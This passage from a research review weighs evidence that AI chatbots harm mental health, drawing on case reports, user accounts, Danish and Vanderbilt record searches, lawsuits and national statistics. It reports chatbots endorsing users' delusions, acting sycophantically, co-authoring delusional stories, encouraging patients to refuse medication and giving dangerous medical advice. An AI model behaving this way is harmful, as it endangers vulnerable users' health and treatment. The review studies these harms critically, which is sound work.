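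Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Sleep loss can also bring on mania, and mania makes people talk more, so the long conversations may have been a symptom. The transcript is much better evidence that the chatbot interfered with treatment than that it caused the episode, and interference does harm whatever started the illness. If chatbots persuade patients to refuse medication, episodes may last longer, which would raise prevalence even if no more people fell ill.

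*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises a report by Palaniyappan et al. on another patient who fits this pattern, a 19-year-old in his first episode of psychosis who spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. His illness seemed to resist treatment because he was not taking his tablets, and the chatbot had backed his fear of them. He improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him rebuild contact with other people.

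Chatbots can also cause psychosis without encouraging any delusion. In a case from Eichenberger et al., cited by Abesadze and colleagues, a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting a chatbot. The bromide poisoned him, causing paranoia and hallucinations. Less flattering replies would not have prevented this illness, because bad medical advice caused it.

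Reviews can make the number of such cases look larger than it is. Abesadze and colleagues describe their material as 35 clinical cases, but these are 35 publications. They include opinion articles, a survey of students, a review of news stories and a Danish study of 38 patients, so they can't be added up to get a number of people harmed.

### What 185 people reported

The Human Line Project, a support group in Montreal, collects accounts from people who say a chatbot damaged their mental health or that of someone close to them. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed the responses submitted to the group's online form between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, they had 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners and others.

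Clinicians judged that 102 of the 185 accounts described delusions. Of those, 50 reported that the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious (47 accounts), and grandiose beliefs outnumbered persecutory ones 58 to 35. Over half of all the accounts mentioned social isolation, a third a relationship breakdown, and 17% job loss. Four described a death by suicide.

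These figures describe people who looked for a place to report harm. People who recovered after a bad week with a chatbot would have little reason to fill in the form, and those a chatbot had helped would have none. Morrin and colleagues therefore present the results as an early warning signal and make no claim about how common such harm is. Two of the researchers have received funding from OpenAI for other work, and another runs the support group.

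Some of the figures are also less reliable than others because the raters agreed less about them. The raters judged that 45% of the accounts described a new mental illness, but they often disagreed on this point, so the figure is weaker evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill than it sounds. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.35 for new mental illness and 0.52 for the presence of delusions.

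The form for relatives also had no question about earlier diagnoses. Only 9% of the relatives' accounts mentioned one, compared with 55% of the first-hand accounts. Many of the apparently new illnesses may therefore have a history that nobody recorded.

Only 86 accounts gave a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and it also let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. The timing suggests these changes may have contributed, but the support group opened its form in August, and people were most likely to report something recent.

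News reports select even more heavily for the worst outcomes. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 35 concerned a death by suicide, compared with four of the 185 accounts. Most of the articles relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited police or medical records.

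### Searches of medical notes in Denmark and Tennessee

Two teams searched the notes that clinicians write about every patient, rather than relying on volunteers or news reports. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the records of the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Østergaard had proposed in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions. Among nearly 54,000 patients, they found 38 (about 0.07%) whose notes suggested that a chatbot might have harmed their mental health.

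Worsened delusions were the most common problem. According to Abesadze and colleagues, the notes also described suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, mania and compulsive requests for reassurance. The median age of the 38 patients was 28. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as saying that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Doctors can reasonably pass on this warning because it has little downside and the possible harm is serious, even though the study cannot show how often the harm occurs.

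In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They started with 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, searched the patients' notes for words related to AI, and kept only those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two people read the matching notes. The final group had 73 patients, whom they divided into three groups.

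According to the notes, using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used chatbots for harmless purposes, such as finding recipes.

Seventeen of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened were in their first episode, compared with three of the 17 whose chatbot use was harmless and eight of the 28 with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues infer that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but clinicians also take a fuller history when symptoms are new, and ask what has changed in the person's life. They may therefore be more likely to record chatbot use for these patients than for someone they have treated for ten years.

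Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They occurred about once a month, compared with once every four or five months before. Chatbot use grew steeply over the same years, so some increase would probably have happened with any model.

### Four roles a chatbot can play in psychosis

Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 patients using a scheme that Flathers, Roux and Torous published in 2026. It describes four ways a chatbot can be involved in psychosis.

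| Type | What the chatbot does | Patients at Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in someone who was healthy | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by endorsing distorted ideas | 18 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Most of the patients were classed as amplifier cases, which fits the view that chatbots mainly worsen existing illnesses. But the types overlap, as Pierre and colleagues' patient shows. She had no history of psychosis, which suggests the chatbot was a catalyst. She and the chatbot developed the story of her brother together over a night, which suggests it was also a coauthor. When she relapsed, she thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone, which makes it an object of her delusion.

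The Vanderbilt study probably found no chatbots acting as coauthors because it relied on clinical notes. A doctor might write that "patient reports ChatGPT confirmed his beliefs", but would rarely record whether the patient or the chatbot introduced each part of the story. Researchers need the conversation itself to see that, and in both published transcripts the chatbot added material of its own.

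The table also seems to conflict with the number of first episodes. Seventeen patients were in a first episode but only three cases were catalysts, so in at least 14 first episodes the raters did not think a chatbot had started the psychosis. The likely explanation is that Bergson and colleagues define a first episode as the first time someone seeks psychiatric help for psychotic symptoms, which often build up for months beforehand.

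Hospital statistics may not separate amplifiers from catalysts as clearly as the definitions do. If a chatbot amplifies a 22-year-old's faint early suspicions, he may end up in hospital when he would otherwise have recovered at home, and he would then count as a new case. A rise in first episodes would therefore not prove that chatbots make healthy people psychotic.

### Why these rates cannot be compared with OpenAI's

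Bergson and colleagues' 0.013%, the Danish rate and OpenAI's estimate measure different things. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, in 0.01% of messages. Bergson and colleagues say that their figure "converges with" this estimate, and the Danish rate is also 0.07%.

| | Denmark | Vanderbilt | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 215,712 patients who had received mental health care | Everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week |
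| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 | One week |
| What counts as a case | Notes suggest that a chatbot may have harmed the patient's mental health in any way | A psychotic disorder, and notes suggest that chatbot use made it worse | Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |
| Share of people | 0.07% | 0.013% | 0.07% |

The two figures cover different periods, which greatly affects the comparison. The Vanderbilt search covered about 176 weeks. If each of the 28 patients was affected for four weeks, an average of 0.64 patients would be affected in any given week (28 × 4 ÷ 176). That is 0.0003% of 215,712, more than 200 times lower than OpenAI's weekly figure. The gap does not show that either count is wrong. OpenAI's figure includes people whose psychosis has nothing to do with ChatGPT, as well as harmless messages that its software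 flagged by mistake. The Vanderbilt figure leaves out everyone who never saw a doctor there.

The similarity between 0.013% and 0.01% is even less meaningful, because the first is a share of patients and the second is a share of messages. If everyone with symptoms wrote twice as many messages about them, the second figure would double without anyone else falling ill.

The Vanderbilt figure also depends on the choice of denominator. Only people with a psychotic disorder could count as cases, but the 0.013% is a share of all mental health patients, most of whom presumably had other conditions. If 5% of them had a psychotic disorder, the rate among those 10,800 people would be 0.26%, 20 times as high. Comparing the Danish and Vanderbilt figures is also unreliable, because the Danish team counted several kinds of harm and Bergson and colleagues counted only one.

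### What the notes leave out

Chatbot use appears in medical notes only if someone mentions it and the clinician thinks it worth recording. Østergaard says of the 38 Danish cases that we are "only seeing the tip of the iceberg". The Vanderbilt search gives some idea of how much harmless use goes unrecorded. If there were 10,800 patients with psychosis and a tenth of them used chatbots, there would be more than 1,000 users, but the search found recorded use in only 45. Clinicians have more reason to record a worrying conversation than a harmless one, so they probably miss a smaller share of the harm than of the harmless use.

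Surveys find far more use. Diel and colleagues cite estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, though the surveys covered the general public or chatbot users, not psychiatric patients. Even patients who admit to using a chatbot may not reveal what they told it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that some patients don't disclose this content. The London man's doctors could only see that ChatGPT had argued against his medication because he gave them the transcript.

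Under-recording also makes trends hard to interpret. Mentions of potentially harmful chatbot use in the Danish notes became more frequent, and Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. Suppose 100 patients a year come to harm, and the share whose notes mention it rises from 5% to 20% after clinicians read about AI psychosis in the news. Recorded cases would rise from five to 20 a year even though the number of people harmed stayed the same. News coverage may also make patients and their families quicker to blame a chatbot than they were in 2023.

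The notes can also overstate a chatbot's role. A clinician who writes that a chatbot made a patient worse is usually relying on the patient or a relative, who may have noticed the chatbot use only because the patient had begun to behave strangely. Neither study could check the notes against the conversations.

Both studies also lack a comparison group, and better record-keeping would not supply one. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 people with psychosis, 400 of whom use chatbots. If chatbots make no difference and 30% of both users and non-users relapse within a year, 120 users will still relapse, some of them after spending the previous fortnight talking to ChatGPT. A search of the notes for chatbots would find those people but miss the 180 non-users who relapsed and the 280 users who stayed well.

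Vanderbilt's groups do not fill this gap, because all the patients had a psychotic disorder and were divided by how AI appeared in their notes. Researchers could instead ask every new patient, and people of the same age and background who are not ill, about their chatbot use, then compare how heavily the two groups used chatbots before the patients' symptoms began. Bergson and colleagues recommend asking about AI routinely, which would be a start. Researchers would still have to separate use before the first symptoms from use that the symptoms had increased.

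### Records of benefit

Chatbots may also have helped some of the patients in the Danish notes. According to Aarhus University, some used a chatbot to understand their symptoms and others to feel less lonely. Østergaard accepts that chatbots may have a place in educating patients or in psychotherapy, but says the trials so far have not impressed him.

Medical notes are likely to understate benefit even more than harm. People who feel better have fewer appointments, and a doctor has little reason to record that a patient slept well after talking to a chatbot. The Vanderbilt study could not have found a benefit, because its categories were harmless use, worsened psychosis and delusions about AI. The Human Line Project collected only accounts of harm. So none of these sources can show whether chatbots do psychiatric patients more harm than good.

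### Lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Families and former users have taken similar accounts to court. The first American lawsuit to blame an AI company for a death on these grounds was filed in October 2024 against the companion chatbot service Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to the plaintiffs' petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). More families later sued. KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after a mediated settlement with the family of a teenager who died by suicide. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding what caused the death.

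The suits against OpenAI are still at an early stage. In February 2026 the California court brought 12 of them together so that one judge could handle trial preparations. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant, and in August the judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

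The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn people about its risks. They also allege that its memory, human-like manner, sycophancy and constant availability made users psychologically dependent. Some suits concern suicides and others delusions in people who survived. In one of the delusion cases, a man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT worsened his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. The plaintiffs have yet to prove these allegations.

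OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products. If the court decides that it is a product, the trials will focus largely on its design, and the plaintiffs will have more reason to seek evidence of how OpenAI tuned and tested its models.

In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Their main claim is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

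OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgment, arguing that the first filings in such cases often leave out relevant facts. As the defendant, it has an interest in saying so, but the London case shows how this could happen. A lawyer could quote several pages of what ChatGPT wrote to that man, and a reader who did not know about the drugs would blame the chatbot for his illness.

The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how often chatbots cause harm. According to the plaintiffs' petition, ChatGPT has 67.7 million weekly users in the United States. If about one in 10,000 of them died by suicide each year, as in the general population, there would be nearly 6,800 deaths annually even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some of those people would have confided in it. The content of the conversations and the person's condition beforehand could distinguish a case in which the chatbot contributed.

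### What evidence from the courts could add

Lawsuits may produce evidence that researchers have been unable to get. Courts can order a company to disclose complete conversations, and plaintiffs can supply medical records and testimony from people who knew the user. Together these could show whether a belief or a suicidal thought came before or after the chatbot's encouragement. In April 2026 a California judge gave OpenAI a deadline to hand one user's chat logs to the lawyers of his former girlfriend, who feared that he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

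Disclosure could also reveal how well OpenAI's warning systems work. One family alleges that the company kept detailed records of the themes in their son's conversations and could have stopped the dangerous conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If internal records show that the software flagged, say, 25 of 33 users before they came to harm, the company's failure would be in how it responded to the warnings. If the software flagged only five, the detectors behind OpenAI's weekly estimates probably miss many people in danger. Either figure would come from unusual cases, since lawyers tend to take cases with long, explicit conversations, which are the easiest to detect.

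In a copyright case brought by newspapers, a federal judge ordered a much larger disclosure, telling OpenAI to share 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A sample of that size could show how often chatbots endorse delusions in ordinary use. But researchers could not link the anonymous logs to hospital admissions, and the order restricts who may see them.

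Some evidence may also become inaccessible. Companies often settle before trial, and bankruptcy puts a company's records up for sale. In Character.AI's bankruptcy case, a group of state attorneys general asked the court to address privacy and the protection of minors before the company sold its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. The safeguards they want are reasonable, since the data include teenagers' private conversations, but they would make it harder for researchers to study those conversations unless a court or regulator arranges access under strict conditions.

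## National statistics and whether an effect could show in them yet

Clinical notes and lawsuits record only cases where someone has linked a chatbot to an illness. National statistics count illness and suicide regardless of cause, so they could in principle reveal a harm or benefit that nobody had traced to AI. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and American and English figures since then show no clear sign of harm or benefit. In the United States, depression has fallen and the number of suicides has barely changed. England's latest survey found more illness than the previous one, but most of that rise probably predates chatbots.

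### American figures since 2021

The main American source is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which questions more than 60,000 people aged 12 and over each year. The federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs it. The table shows the percentage of people who reported each problem in the previous 12 months, using figures from SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026).

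| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive episode, adults | 8.5 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Major depressive episode, ages 12 to 17 | 20.8 | 19.5 | 18.1 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| Serious thoughts of suicide, adults | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Suicide plan, adults | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Suicide attempt, adults | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Suicide attempt, ages 12 to 17 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

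Adult depression fell by 0.8 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, a drop that chance would not easily explain. The rate among teenagers fell much more, but that decline may have begun before ChatGPT. The teenage rate was 1.3 points lower in 2022 than in 2021, though that difference could be due to chance. Moderate or severe anxiety symptoms among adults fell from 7.4% to 6.6% between 2024 and 2025, but the survey only added the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, in 2024, so it has no anxiety scores from before chatbots.

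The series is also too short to show what would have happened without AI. SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* warns against combining these figures with those from 2020 or earlier, because the survey's methods changed. That leaves two years before ChatGPT, both affected by the pandemic. Depression may have fallen because the distress of those years wore off, and it might have fallen faster or more slowly without chatbots.

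Among adults, by contrast, the share who had made a suicide plan rose from 1.4% in 2023 to 1.8% in 2024, again more than chance would easily explain. Of all the American figures, this one best fits the timing of a possible harm from chatbots. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum, found that posts about emotional support from ChatGPT or attachment to it began to rise in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

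The age pattern fits much less well. SAMHSA (2026) reports that suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts all became less common among people aged 12 to 17 and 18 to 25 between 2021 and 2025, so the adult increase must come from people aged 26 and over. CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* shows the same split. Over those four years, the share of visits that were for suspected attempts fell by 20.8% among 12- to 17-year-olds and rose by between 1.4% and 15.2% in every age group from 26 upwards.

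According to the Pew surveys, adults under 30 are about twice as likely as adults in general to get emotional support from chatbots. If chatbots were driving the increase, it should have appeared first in that age group. Chatbots might still be driving it if they affect older users differently, or if something else helped young people more than chatbots harmed them, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

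Statistics on suicide deaths go back further. Garnett and Zehner (2025), in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*, report that the rate rose from 2003 to 2018 and then levelled off, at 14.2 deaths per 100,000 people in 2018 and 14.1 in 2023. Deaths peaked at 49,476 in 2022, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 deaths in 2024 and 48,789 in 2025. The 2025 count is provisional and will probably rise a little as late death certificates arrive.

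Two yearly counts of this size could easily differ by about 600 by chance, even if the underlying risk never changed. Chatbots could therefore have caused or prevented several hundred deaths in a year without a noticeable change in the total. KFF suggests that the small decline since 2022 may be partly due to the pandemic receding, expanded benefits and 988, the national crisis line. 988 opened in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, so their effects are hard to separate in a national total.

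### England's survey

NHS England's *Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey* interviews people in randomly chosen households. It found a common mental health condition, such as depression or an anxiety disorder, in 17.6% of people aged 16 to 64 in 2007, 18.9% in 2014 and 22.6% in 2023/4. *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise* (Stokel-Walker, 2025) gives the 1993 figure as 15.5%, so the increase began decades ago.

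The rise sped up after 2014, from about 0.2 points a year to about 0.4. But there was no survey between 2014 and 2023, so the faster rise could have come in the late 2010s, during the pandemic or in the months after it. Interviews for the 2023 survey ran from March 2023 to July 2024 (Ridout, Keyes and colleagues, *Methods*). ChatGPT had been out for less than four months when they began, so it is unlikely to have caused much of the nine-year change.

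Some of the rise may not reflect more illness. Only 29.4% of households took part, compared with 57% in 2014, so the two samples may differ in ways that weighting doesn't correct. The share of adults who screened positive for ADHD also rose, from 9.7% to 13.9%. ADHD begins in childhood, so it is unlikely that so many more adults developed it in nine years. More likely, people have become readier to recognise and report symptoms, which could also have inflated the figures for depression and anxiety.

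Results were worst among 16- to 24-year-olds, whose rate of common conditions rose from 17.5% in 2007 to 25.8%. However, only about 320 of the 6,912 people interviewed (4.6%) were in this age group, so the margin of error is roughly five points either way.

The survey is even weaker for psychosis. Brown, Liubertiene and colleagues estimate in *Psychotic Disorder* that the share of adults with a psychotic disorder in the past year was 0.4% in 2007, 0.7% in 2014 and 0.4% in 2023/4, based on 23, 26 and 16 cases. The rate would have to nearly double before another survey of this kind could distinguish the change from chance. Interviewing also ended two months after GPT-4o was released, and most of the chatbot-related cases that Bergson and colleagues found at Vanderbilt date from after it.

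### Testing for a break in a series

An interrupted time series is a better test than comparing two years by eye. Researchers fit a trend to the months before an event, extend it forward, and check whether the later figures jump away from it or change slope.

The pandemic's effect on psychiatric treatment showed up quickly in the data. *Changes in youth public psychiatric service utilization during the COVID-19 pandemic* tracked how many young Italians started psychiatric medication each week. The rate fell from 2.23 to 1.30 per 100,000 in the first lockdown, then rose to 2.79 after that lockdown and 4.10 after the second. The first lockdown immediately cut the rate by about half, adjusting for the earlier trend.

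No published test of this kind appears to compare illness rates with the arrival of chatbots, and such a test would be much harder to interpret. A lockdown starts for everybody on a known date, whereas people took up chatbots over several years. A researcher who looked for a break in November 2022 might miss one that began when emotional use grew in 2024, while a researcher who tested every month would eventually find a break by chance. The Italian figures were already rising in 2020, so an analyst who started in 2022 could mistake an old rise for a new one.

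### How small a change a survey can detect

An earlier illustration supposed that AI worsened the symptoms of 30% of adults by 0.1 SD, which raised the share above a cut-off from 10% to 10.56%. Whether two surveys could detect that rise depends on the standard error of the difference between them:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two surveys and n is the number of people in each. With 10,000 people in each survey and shares near 10%, the standard error is about 0.42 points. The margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 0.83 points, so a true rise of 0.56 points would usually go undetected.

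With about 22,000 people in each survey, the margin shrinks to 0.56 points. Researchers would still have only a 50% chance of a significant result, because half of all samples would by luck show a smaller rise than the true one. For an 80% chance, they would need about 46,000 people in each survey. The 0.3-point fall in the earlier example, where a therapy chatbot reached a quarter of all ill adults, is harder to detect. Just shrinking the margin to 0.3 points would take about 76,000 people in each survey.

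These calculations assume that every adult is equally likely to take part. Real surveys are less precise because they sample people in clusters and give some answers more weight than others. The American estimate of adult depression in 2025 has a standard error of 0.20 points, the same as a simple random sample of about 17,000 people, although the survey is more than three times that size. The margin of error on a year-to-year change is about 0.55 points. At a starting rate of 8%, the same harm from AI would add just under 0.5 points, which would probably be too small to detect even in one of the largest mental health surveys in the world.

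Average scores are more sensitive than shares above a cut-off because they use everyone's answers. In the same illustration, the national average worsens by 0.03 SD, and surveys of about 8,500 people each would have a margin of error of that size. Statistical agencies could help by publishing average PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores every year alongside the share of probable cases.

A larger sample would not separate AI's effect from other causes. The American adult depression rate changed by 0.8 points in the latest year and the teenage rate by 2.7 points between 2023 and 2024, and nobody has established why. AI's effect would probably build up over several years, so in any one year it might be a fifth of a point or less. A survey large enough to detect a change that small would also pick up the effects of rents, unemployment and a bad flu season.

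### Designs that could isolate AI

Outages and bans, which abruptly remove access to AI, are natural experiments that could separate its effects from other influences. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to study programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compared their activity before and after the ban with that of a control group, then repeated the analysis for April 2022, when there was no ban, as a check.

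A similar study of mental health would need an outcome that can change within hours or days. An outage would not cause clinical depression within a day, but it might change how many people contact a crisis line. If a line normally takes 1,000 calls in an evening, the number would have to rise or fall by more than about 60 to be distinguishable from chance variation. Like the deactivation experiments, such a study would measure the effect of losing access to a chatbot rather than the effect of having used one.

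General-purpose chatbots have had few staggered launches that researchers can study, but their effects varied in strength across settings. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compared courses where students could easily substitute AI for their own ability with courses where they could not, before and after the autumn of 2022. Researchers could similarly compare mental health in regions or occupations with high and low chatbot use.

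Suppose 40% of adults use chatbots in one group of regions and 20% in another, and use worsens symptoms by 0.1 SD. The share above the cut-off would then rise by about 0.37 percentage points more in the first group. Detecting that difference would take about 100,000 people in each group of regions in each of the two years, or 400,000 in all. Only health records or very large routine surveys cover that many people. Regions that took up chatbots early are probably also younger and richer, and their mental health might have changed differently even without chatbots.

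Age limits create a sharper boundary. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, but that young people can easily sign up with a false age. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, as Barnes and colleagues did at the age limit in Australia's social media law. But if a tenth of 17-year-olds used the service, half of those users lost access, and the loss improved their symptoms by 0.1 SD, the share of all 17-year-olds above the symptom cut-off would fall by only about 0.08 percentage points, too little for any general population survey to detect. A better study would recruit users of both ages before a limit takes effect and follow them afterwards, including those who move to another chatbot.

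Health registers linked to usage data would be best suited to studying rare and severe illness. Sweden and its Nordic neighbours record everyone's hospital admissions and prescriptions under a personal identity number, so researchers do not have to rely on volunteers or people's memories. If a country of 10 million has 2,000 new cases of psychosis a year, chance would rarely make two years differ by more than about 125 cases, so a register could reveal a rise of 10%, or 200 cases. Without linked usage data, it would not show whether the extra patients had used a chatbot.

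*Prescription psychostimulants, atomoxetine and the risk of psychosis in adults* describes how Swedish researchers studied a similar question about medicines. For 3,770 adults with a history of psychosis, they compared each person's psychotic episodes in the year before starting an ADHD drug or another stimulant with those in the year after. Because each person is compared with themselves, lasting differences between people, such as family history, cannot distort the result.

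With patients' consent, researchers could match dated records of chatbot use to admissions in the same way. It would make sense to start with people who have been ill before, because they have more episodes. A fifth of the Swedish patients had one during the two years, whereas a study of the general public might need hundreds of thousands of participants to record a few dozen episodes. If 10% of patients normally relapse within a year, a comparison of 2,000 chatbot users with 2,000 similar non-users would be just large enough to detect a rise to 12%. Reverse causation would remain a risk, since early symptoms can increase chatbot use.
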